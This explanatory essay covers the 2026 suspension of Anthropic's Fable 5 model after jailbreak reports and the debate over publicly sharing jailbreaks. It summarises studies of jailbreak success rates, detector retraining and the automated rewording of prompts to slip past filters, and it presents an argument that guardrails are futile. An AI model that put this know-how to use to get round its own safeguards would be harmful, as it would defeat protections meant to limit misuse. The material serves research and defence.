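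Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It said that getting a model to continue after a refusal was a known weakness of nearly all language models and didn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model more widely and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the classifiers.

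The dispute was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. If a jailbreak is anything that gets answers a developer trained a model to refuse, some of Pliny's examples probably qualified. Anthropic was using a stricter definition, under which a jailbreak must also give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. But by the end of June it had departed from that definition, writing that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor, which is a better description of what Pliny had shown.

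### Amazon's private report

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models through its cloud service. Amazon researchers reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Amazon gave these findings to Anthropic first. This is probably true, because Anthropic apparently had time to ask an outside expert about the report before anyone expected an order.

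On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called Trump administration officials to say that its researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An Amazon spokesperson gave a milder description, saying that governments often ask the company for advice about security risks. ITPro reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the most advanced models in general, without singling out Anthropic.

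An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and would say only that there was a "national security threat". Both accounts may be accurate, since the first describes the attempt at persuasion and the second describes the ultimatum.

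The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and was an export control, a type of rule that normally restricts what companies may sell or send abroad. It covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality while they were using the models, so it switched off both models for all customers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the loss of access at 9:59 p.m.

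The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials wanted to take Fable 5 away from everyone, Americans included, and knew the order would do so. This is likely, because they had already spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model.

#### Why people blamed Pliny

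Pliny's post was public, while few people had seen Amazon's report, so it was natural to connect the suspension with Pliny's jailbreak. 0DIN, a security firm that makes a tool for testing models against known jailbreaks, called the jailbreak the "proximate cause" of the suspension and wrote that the publicity around it had put the model "on a regulator's desk".

Anthropic traces the order to Amazon's report, and so do the sources who spoke to Axios, some of whom were explaining the government's side. Neither account mentions Pliny. Officials may have seen the post on X and become more willing to believe Amazon because of it, but there is no evidence of this.

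0DIN had also found 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when Anthropic shut off access, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. It hadn't finished testing Fable 5, so the improvement was probably smaller than the difference in these counts. Still, Fable 5 had several known weaknesses that week. Amazon's researchers differed from others who had found them mainly because their employer could reach senior officials by phone.

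### The case for the order

Amazon, which had warned officials, was a credible source because it knew Anthropic's models well and, as an investor, stood to lose from a suspension. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The person said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

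An administration official gave a broader reason, saying that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none of them reached the level of Mythos. Models at or above that level would have to go through the administration until the government had strengthened its own defences, which the official thought could take a few weeks.

This reasoning doesn't depend much on whether what Amazon's researchers got out of the model was harmful. Fable 5 was Mythos with safeguards around it, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Once someone had bypassed the safeguards in a small way, officials had reason to wonder whether someone else could bypass them more extensively, perhaps before government agencies had repaired their own systems.

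The complaint that Anthropic wouldn't act is weaker. The model had been public for only three days, so Anthropic had the report for at most that long, and developers usually need longer to train and test a new classifier. But Anthropic could have paused access immediately, and according to the official, it refused.

### Anthropic's case against it

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, called the suspension a misunderstanding. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It added that if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

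That last argument assumes that the government would apply the same standard to everyone. The official had told Axios that it wouldn't, because only Mythos was powerful enough to matter. But other companies would eventually have models as powerful, and they would then face the same question.

Anthropic's best evidence came from tests on weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic also asked eight models to show how to exploit the one flaw, and all eight, including the small and comparatively old Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Amazon's jailbreak therefore gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from a model the government had not acted against.

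#### Katie Moussouris's appraisal

The outside expert Anthropic consulted was Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who had criticised the confidentiality rules of OpenAI's bug bounty in 2023. She set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outsider who had read Amazon's paper.

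She explained that the researchers had used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She thought Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work for them, since people who protect software need to find flaws, repair them and check the repairs every day. In her view, the researchers hadn't bypassed the safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

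Moussouris was probably wrong about the word "bypass". By her own account, Fable 5 refused at first and the researchers got it to do the work anyway, which Shen and colleagues would have called a jailbreak. Her claims about the harm are better supported, because her description of the paper agrees with Anthropic's tests and she knows the subject as well as almost anyone. But Anthropic had chosen her, and nobody else could check her reading while the paper stayed private.

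The test material also limits what anyone can conclude. Weaker models can often find flaws that are already public or that researchers planted themselves. A test using such flaws can show that the safeguards failed, but it reveals little about whether the same method would have unlocked the abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic says it would not have, and it spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. On 12 June, though, officials had only the report, which did not answer that question.

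Moussouris also objected to the use of export controls. She had served on the American expert group that renegotiated part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement. In 2013 the agreement's members added a rule on "intrusion software" so broad that it accidentally covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks, and it took years to win exemptions for them. She expected the Fable order to do similar damage. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it to defend their systems.

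#### Doubts about the motive

Dozens of security professionals urged the government to "Free Fable" in an open letter on 15 June, CyberScoop reported. Most of them hadn't read Amazon's paper, so the letter shows how much they valued the model but is weak evidence about how serious the jailbreak was.

CyberScoop also quoted Senator Mark Warner, who asked whether the order came from objective security concerns "or something else". He said the administration had weakened other export controls and made no secret of its hostility to Anthropic. The Pentagon had already named the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

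There is some evidence that hurt feelings played a part. Willison quoted a report on the talks in Washington in which a source close to the administration's thinking said an "attitude fix" might be enough, so that nobody felt dismissed. If so, the jailbreak can't have been the whole problem. The remark doesn't prove that the security concern was a pretext, since officials can be alarmed by a warning and also resent the company for dismissing it.

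Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Transformer also thought truly dangerous models probably needed government oversight, but called the suspension the worst kind of licensing because it came after the release and followed no agreed tests or thresholds.

### The return and the stricter classifier

On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

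Under the conditions summarised by Steptoe, another law firm, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. According to Anthropic's own list, the government would get early access to any model that considerably advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, and could test both before release. Anthropic would also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) read this as an attempt to settle security concerns in advance and avoid another delay.

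The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, though that figure doesn't show how well it would block other methods. Anthropic added that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it ordered the suspension.

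The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, a precaution it calls a safety margin, and had made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for any earlier model. Anthropic didn't publish how often the new classifier flags harmless requests, so it's hard to say how much worse it made the model for programmers. The Decoder noted that users had complained about Fable 5's strictness even before the suspension.

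To see who pays for the false alarms, it helps to know how Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as breaking into a system to test it. Security professionals do this legitimately, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can find too. Anthropic would prefer to allow most of this but blocks a large fraction.
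- **Benign use**, such as debugging, which the classifiers block only by mistake.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers had reached the low-risk group, so the company had tightened its safeguards against something it didn't consider very dangerous. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found capable of the same work, so a real attacker would probably have lost little. The classifier makes more sense as part of the settlement with the government than as protection against Amazon's method.

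Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction was too pessimistic, since Anthropic blocked nearly all uses of the method, but the second seems to have been right. On 2 July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stopped defenders from finding flaws that others could still find.

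### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks, and said it would set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The HackerOne programme's terms differ sharply from those of Anthropic's paid biology programme. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers it affects.

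Jailbreakers can therefore eventually take public credit, but those who want money, or want to post a jailbreak the day they find it, have little reason to use the channel.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about biological ones. After the suspension, Anthropic badly needed to show it had a credible way to receive reports. That probably explains the timing, but some of the extra secrecy about biology would be reasonable even without pressure, because nobody can withdraw instructions for a biological weapon once they are public.

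### Rating a jailbreak from CJS-0 to CJS-4

Officials and Anthropic had argued about how serious Amazon's finding was without any common way to measure it. Early in July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four criteria:

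1. **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
2. **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models somebody needs to turn it into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that adding up the four scores gives the initial level. Anthropic can raise it, for instance if a fix will take a long time or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but can't lower it.

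In an invented example, a model refuses to discuss anything that looks like a security flaw, and someone finds a prompt that makes it point out the mistake in a ten-line exercise from a beginners' programming textbook. They post the prompt on Reddit, and it works for everyone on the first try. The jailbreak would score high for ease and get full marks for discoverability because it is public. It would get 0 for breadth because it works on only one flaw, and 0 for capability gain because the textbook explains the mistake on the next page. Under Anthropic's rules, a 0 for capability gain makes a jailbreak CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Without that rule, a harmless prompt could score points just for being popular and easy to use.

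At the other extreme, one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

A jailbreak's rating also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored well above 0 for capability gain. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

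By the same logic, Amazon's jailbreak was presumably CJS-0, or close to it, since every model Anthropic tried could match its most worrying result. But the scale might not have prevented the order, because it rates what a jailbreak has been shown to do, and officials were worried about what this one suggested about the rest of the safeguards. They could also have disputed the score for capability gain, which depends on a judgment about what attackers can already do.

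Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to work on it, but they object to companies grading jailbreaks of their own models, because a company has an interest in calling them minor. They would give the job to an independent body. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks are a security problem nobody will ever fully solve, so organisations need a standard way to decide which ones to deal with first, a lesson that took the software industry two decades to learn.

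A jailbreak gets the maximum score for discoverability if it is public, and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Posting a jailbreak on Reddit or X therefore raises its official severity, unless it is harmless to begin with. This is sensible as a measure of danger, since more people can use a public jailbreak, but it also gives developers and governments a reason to treat the person who published it as part of the problem.

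### Pliny withholds a jailbreak

On 24 July, about three weeks after Fable 5 came back, Pliny said that they had a universal jailbreak and had decided not to publish it, for fear of "more model bans".

This was a remarkable change for someone known for posting jailbreaks within hours of a model's release. Pliny said they were worried that the government would take another model away from everybody, whereas the usual reason for holding back a jailbreak is that criminals might use it. This worry is consistent with Pliny's belief that people should have access to everything a model can do, because a jailbreak that leads to a suspension reduces their access.

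The fear was reasonable, even though Pliny's June post probably hadn't caused the suspension. Officials had acted on a narrow jailbreak whose results Anthropic could reproduce with weaker models. A public, genuinely universal jailbreak would have given them a much better reason to act.

Even reporting a jailbreak privately might have led to another ban, because Amazon's report had been private and Anthropic had since promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. The only sure way to avoid causing another ban was to tell no one how the jailbreak worked. The developer then couldn't patch it, and anyone else who found the same weakness could keep using it.

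Pliny's silence also left outsiders with no prompt to test, so they could not check the claim. It was plausible, because other researchers were still finding universal jailbreaks in leading models that summer, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic had disputed Pliny's previous claim, even though that one came with screenshots. As of December 2026, it remains unclear whether the jailbreak was universal and whether Pliny ever gave it to a developer.

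## Did public sharing of jailbreaks make models safer?

People had been posting jailbreaks in public for more than three and a half years when Pliny decided to keep one secret in July 2026. Albert and other defenders of public sharing said it exposed weaknesses that developers could then fix. One objection is that it also gave working prompts to people who couldn't have written them. Both claims may be true, since OpenAI's staff could read a Reddit post at the same time as everyone else. Which effect was larger depends on how much developers learned from shared prompts and how much the prompts helped people who only copied them.

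### Did developers fix what people shared?

Jailbreakers say that developers followed their work. Albert was certain that OpenAI used his website. John V told Latent Space that several AI security start-ups had scraped the BASI Discord server to build their products. On the same episode, Pliny said that one of their old jailbreaks needed changes before it made progress in Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, because the company had "trained pretty heavily against that one". All three had an interest in showing that their hobby was useful, though Pliny was also conceding that the prompt had stopped working because it was published.

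Shen and colleagues provide better evidence. They took 55 prompts from the 11 largest clusters in their census, combined each with 390 forbidden questions, and gave each combination to GPT-3.5 five times. They then repeated the test on two later versions of the model. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions answered | With the 55 widely shared prompts | With 129 prompts from smaller clusters |
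|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The shared prompts were nearly as effective in June as in March, then mostly stopped working. By November, a user was much more likely to get an answer by asking the question plainly than by adding a jailbreak. The model refused even to add one and one when the request included one of the failed jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues therefore suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that responded to the jailbreak regardless of the question.

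If they were right, OpenAI had learned to recognise the prompts people were sharing, which supports the defenders' claim. But when the researchers reworded the prompts with simple automatic methods, the average success rate recovered to between 27% and 39%, usually in fewer than ten tries per prompt. The model also answered the plain questions as often as before, so it had not become more careful about the subjects themselves.

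The less popular prompts held up slightly better, and three of them, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time in November. The small difference fits the suspicion, common on Reddit in 2023, that popularity got a prompt patched sooner.

### What a detector can learn from old prompts

Retraining a chatbot takes months, so a developer that wants to respond faster can update a classifier instead. Piet and colleagues tested how well this works in their 2025 study. They wanted to know whether a detector, a classifier that looks only for jailbreaks, could keep up as people moved from one prompt to the next. Real traffic would have been the best test, but companies keep it private. The researchers simulated it from the votes on Jailbreak Chat, Albert's ranked list of prompts:

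1. They took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of the site, leaving out any that needed several messages or had no space for a question.
2. They treated each jailbreak as new on the day it gained the most net votes, and ignored its earlier votes. For days without an archived copy, they estimated the vote count by assuming a steady change between the copies on either side.
3. For each day from late February to late December 2023, they drew ten prompts at random, according to a model of how users choose. This produced 3,000 prompts.
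4. They inserted a different harmful request into each prompt. They also added 900 universal jailbreaks from the data of Shen and colleagues and 19,650 harmless messages that people had sent to the WildChat service.

In the model in step 3, a novice's chance of choosing a prompt is proportional to its net votes, and an experienced user's chance is proportional to how fast its net votes are rising. Novices never choose a prompt with negative net votes, and experienced users never choose one whose net votes are falling. Each draw is equally likely to represent a novice or an experienced user.

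Suppose the site listed three prompts on a certain day, with these invented votes:

| Prompt | Net votes | Change that day | Chance a novice picks it | Chance an experienced user picks it | Expected share of the day's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | −2 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 300 | +5 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| C | 100 | +15 | 10% | 75% | 42.5% |

Prompt C has the fewest votes but the largest share, because experienced users tend to choose it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that half of all users are experienced. If nine in ten were novices, which seems more realistic for a site with one-click copying, C's share would fall to 16.5% and A's would rise to 54%. The simulated traffic therefore probably changed faster than real traffic, which would have made the test harder for the detector.

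#### Error rates

The researchers trained a small language model on the first month of data, with labels that people had checked, and used it to sort the rest. A detector can make two kinds of mistake: missing a jailbreak, or raising a false alarm about a harmless message. Harmless messages vastly outnumber jailbreaks, so even a low rate of false alarms would annoy many people. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that received a million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag a thousand. The researchers held the false alarms at a fixed rate and counted the jailbreaks each detector missed:

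| Detector | Missed with 1% false alarms | Missed with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on labels from people | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The miss rate of the detector that was never retrained rose steadily from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining almost eliminated the problem. For the result in the last row, the detector labelled each week's new messages itself, and the researchers trained its successor as though all those labels were correct. Surprisingly, this worked as well as having people label every message, apparently because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise nearly all of this week's.

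The detector that labelled its own data needed enough checked data to start with. When the researchers gave it one week of checked data instead of a month, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with 0.3% false alarms, compared with 0.2% for a detector that learned from people's labels. When it also retrained monthly instead of weekly, it missed 4.4%, hardly better than not retraining at all (4.5%).

The detector also did badly on two types of machine-generated jailbreak that weren't in the data. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one type and 14% of the other. A second method caught 51% and 79%. When a message produces a harmful answer, this method separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and checks whether that jailbreak also works with ten other harmful requests. It missed more jailbreaks than the retrained detector on the main data, so the researchers suggest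 using it to alert human analysts to new threats.

#### What this implies about sharing

Piet and colleagues' results suggest how public sharing might help developers, though the researchers didn't set out to test this. A ranked list leads many people to send nearly the same text. In the simulation, 76 prompts supplied 3,000 messages, or about 39 each, so a prompt that a detector learned one week would appear again repeatedly. Someone who invents a jailbreak and uses it alone gives a developer far less to learn from.

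However, the detector learned from simulated traffic, whereas a real developer could retrain it on its own users' messages without visiting Jailbreak Chat. The public list would help most at the beginning, as a source of examples that people had already labelled.

The low error rates also depend on the researchers' stated assumption that attackers don't know about the detector and don't adapt to it. But communities on Reddit and Discord reworded prompts as soon as they failed. The data include some of this adaptation, because the votes record people moving to newer prompts, but nobody in 2023 was trying to beat this particular detector.

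Two other studies support the idea that developers can learn a lot from a few examples. In *Rapid Response* (2024), researchers trained a classifier on a few observed jailbreaks and similar ones generated automatically. It blocked many attacks of the same kinds and many of other kinds, with only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers collected tactics from jailbreaks written by real users and turned them into training data for safer models. Both methods needed initial examples. Public posts can supply them, but so can private reports and a company's own records.

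### Old jailbreaks on new models

On the day of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, 0DIN got 11 jailbreaks from its existing catalogue to work on the model "with no new research required". If developers had learned the general lesson from each shared jailbreak, old ones should fail on new models.

0DIN has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a scanner that runs such tests, and its post invites readers to download a brochure and request a trial. The post doesn't give the size of the catalogue or explain what counted as working, so readers can't turn the counts into rates or tell how harmful the answers were. The firm did report a large improvement over earlier Claude models as well as the remaining failures, though the improvement doesn't help it sell a scanner.

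The result is weak evidence about public sharing in particular. 0DIN pays researchers bounties for jailbreaks they report responsibly, so at least part of its catalogue presumably came from private reports.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., October 2026) gives a more careful answer, though for different models. It tested eight models whose weights anyone can download, giving each one 264 harmful prompts, first unaltered and then inside known types of jailbreak collected from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%.

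The average increase came mostly from the three smaller models, where it was about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The researchers say this could be real robustness or a problem with the automatic graders, which tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a familiar jailbreak, whatever the request inside it, a reaction Shen and colleagues noticed in GPT-3.5 three years earlier.

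Maple and colleagues shared their prompts only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers, partly because the prompts could help attackers. They were also concerned that developers might train their models on the exact test prompts, which would raise scores without making the models safer in general. This second concern weakens the defenders' claim too. A developer that patches the jailbreaks on a public list will do well when tested on that list, but its models may be no better protected against new jailbreaks.

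### What copied prompts did for beginners

Shared prompts worked for a time. In the March 2023 test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of plain questions about illegal activity. Widely shared prompts raised that to 51.7% on average, and the most effective one raised it to 100%.

In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues got weaker results from 448 prompts collected from Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit and Discord. They tested the prompts with 161 malicious questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The models failed to refuse only 20% to 29% of the time, depending on the type of prompt, even though the researchers counted vague, useless replies as successes. Four prompts did much better, getting past refusals more than half the time on average across the three models. A beginner who picked a prompt at random would usually have failed, but sites with votes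 were meant to help people find the best ones.

#### An experiment without shared prompts

The same researchers asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Participants could try as often as they liked, and each received a $15 gift card. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but deliberately gave no examples, so that participants would come up with their own ideas. The experiment therefore doesn't show what ordinary people could do with shared prompts.

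Half of the participants, 46 people, rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10. Of these novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, and ChatGPT refused every time. Many then invented their own approaches and succeeded, though some never got anything. The 46 self-described experts got detailed answers more often, and 41 of them imitated published jailbreaks, sometimes reusing names such as DAN.

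Many people who knew little about jailbreaking could write a jailbreak without help, which is evidence against a strong version of the objection to sharing. The results also suggest that having seen shared prompts helped, although the experts may have differed from the novices in other ways and had rated their own expertise. Permission to use ChatGPT as an assistant made no statistically significant difference. But when the researchers automated the rewriting, their prototype turned 729 of 766 failed prompts into successful ones, so people who couldn't write a jailbreak would soon be able to have a program do it.

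GPT-3.5 was easy to fool, and a fake news story takes no expertise to write or check. These older results are therefore weak evidence about whether a beginner in 2026 could get dangerous technical help from a model with modern classifiers, where copying a universal jailbreak would save far more work.

#### Criminals and government hackers

Some people who copied shared prompts meant harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends*, the security company SlashNext found that most of the chatbots criminals advertised as their own were only connections to jailbroken public ones. SlashNext singled out a jailbreak method called "Anarchy", which may well be the group of prompts by that name that Discord members had asked one another to keep off public platforms. If so, their secrecy did more to hide the prompts from OpenAI than to keep criminals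 from using them. SlashNext sells protection against such threats, and although it found that criminals resold access to jailbroken chatbots, it did not show that their customers achieved much with it.

In January 2025, Google published a review of how government-backed hackers and other attackers had used its Gemini chatbot. Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen only a "handful" of cases in which attackers made low-effort attempts to use publicly known jailbreaks. One group pasted public prompts into Gemini and added requests for code. Gemini wrote a simple conversion script but refused to produce the same thing in another programming language. Fortune (2025) described a group trying several public jailbreaks in this way. The attackers did not find any new techniques, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*.

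Google was describing its own product and could only count the attempts it noticed. Still, these were capable hackers, and the prompts helped them very little, which suggests that copying a public jailbreak does not by itself make someone a serious threat. Google Threat Intelligence Group's later *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, described attackers moving to "industrial-scale application of generative models". That change can't be credited to public jailbreaks without evidence, since many of the tasks attackers want done are ordinary programming that needs no jailbreak.

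### Are guardrails "security theater"?

Pliny and John V think the whole effort to lock models down is misguided. The phrase "security theater", which the Latent Space show notes use for their view, seems to have come from one of the hosts, who compared guardrails to airport pat-downs, where it matters only that the authorities did something. Pliny's own words on the episode were that treating guardrails as safety is "a waste of time". The argument has several parts:

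- Developers are "fighting against infinity", because each new feature gives attackers more to work with and there is always another way to vary a prompt.
- A skilled attacker who meets a refusal will quickly switch to another model, such as a freely downloadable one.
- Every added layer of filters and training makes a model less capable and less creative for everybody else.
- Developers should therefore put their effort into the systems around a model, for example by making sure that an agent can't leak a customer's credit card number.

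If guardrails can't work, showing developers how to improve them achieves little, which is hard to reconcile with Pliny's 2024 claim that jailbreakers were helping developers do their job. Pliny could reply that public jailbreaks teach everyone else not to rely on guardrails, which is a real benefit, though a different one from helping developers.

The best reply to the argument is that a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined person can get past it, because most people aren't that determined. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could measure this by estimating how much time a harmful project takes with the model's help, how much time beginners would be willing to spend, and how much time the safeguards add.

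Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people would spend ten hours on a harmful project, but only ten of them would spend 100 hours. All 100 would do the project if it took ten hours without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards added another 90 hours, only ten people would still do it. The safeguards would prevent 90% of the attempts even though people could still get past them.

In the same example, if one of the ten posts a working jailbreak, the project takes about ten hours again, and the other 90 people come back. The value of a safeguard that makes jailbreaking laborious depends on each attacker having to do the work. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its classifiers made successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", but they don't make one hard to copy. The people who beat one of its earlier designs spent an average of 27 hours on each universal jailbreak, which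 a reader could have pasted in a minute.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) extends the reply to a harder case, downloadable models from which skilled users can remove the safeguards. Its mathematical model compares the harm that safeguards prevent by deterring casual misuse with the defensive work they impede. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that casual misuse would do 100 units of harm and safeguards deter 30% of it, while defensive work is worth 400 units and safeguards make it 5% less productive. The safeguards then prevent 30 units of harm and reduce the value of defensive work by 20, so they are worth having. If they made defensive work 10% less productive, the loss would be 40 units and they would do more harm than good. The full model also includes other benefits and irreversible damage.

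Pliny's complaint about lost capability is serious. The stricter classifier on Fable 5, for example, flagged more harmless coding requests. This shows that the lost capability can outweigh a guardrail's benefits, which is a narrower claim than that guardrails are only for show. Some attackers can also switch models. But Yu and colleagues thought in 2024 that downloadable models were too weak, or too expensive to run, to replace commercial ones, and unskilled users of criminal forums did find them a poor substitute. That objection gets weaker as downloadable models improve, but it will hold as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in models that only their developers can run.

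### The comparison nobody has made

No study compares models developed with public jailbreak sharing to models developed without it. Such a study would be very hard to do because every major chatbot since ChatGPT has faced the same public communities. Shen and colleagues came closest by testing the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. But OpenAI changed many things between June and November 2023, and the researchers could only guess why the prompts stopped working.

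The value of public sharing also depends on the alternatives. In April 2023 the alternative was mostly a form on OpenAI's website that offered no reward. Today a skilled jailbreaker can take some findings to a paid programme or a private reporting channel. If those channels give developers the same information, publishing adds less than it did in 2023, while the harm from a copied prompt grows as models become more capable. But outsiders learn little from private channels. Piet and colleagues could do their study only because Albert's site and Shen's collection were public, and no outside researcher can do the same with the 300,000 messages from Anthropic's 2025 challenge.

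A smaller comparison might be possible, in which researchers match jailbreaks that first appeared on closed Discord servers with similar ones that appeared on Reddit and measure how long each kept working. They would need to test both groups regularly on the same models, because Discord members might have kept their best prompts private, which would make secrecy look more effective than it was. Developers could do this far more accurately from their own records, which would show when people first used each prompt and when it stopped getting answers. OpenAI has never published such a history for DAN or any other jailbreak.
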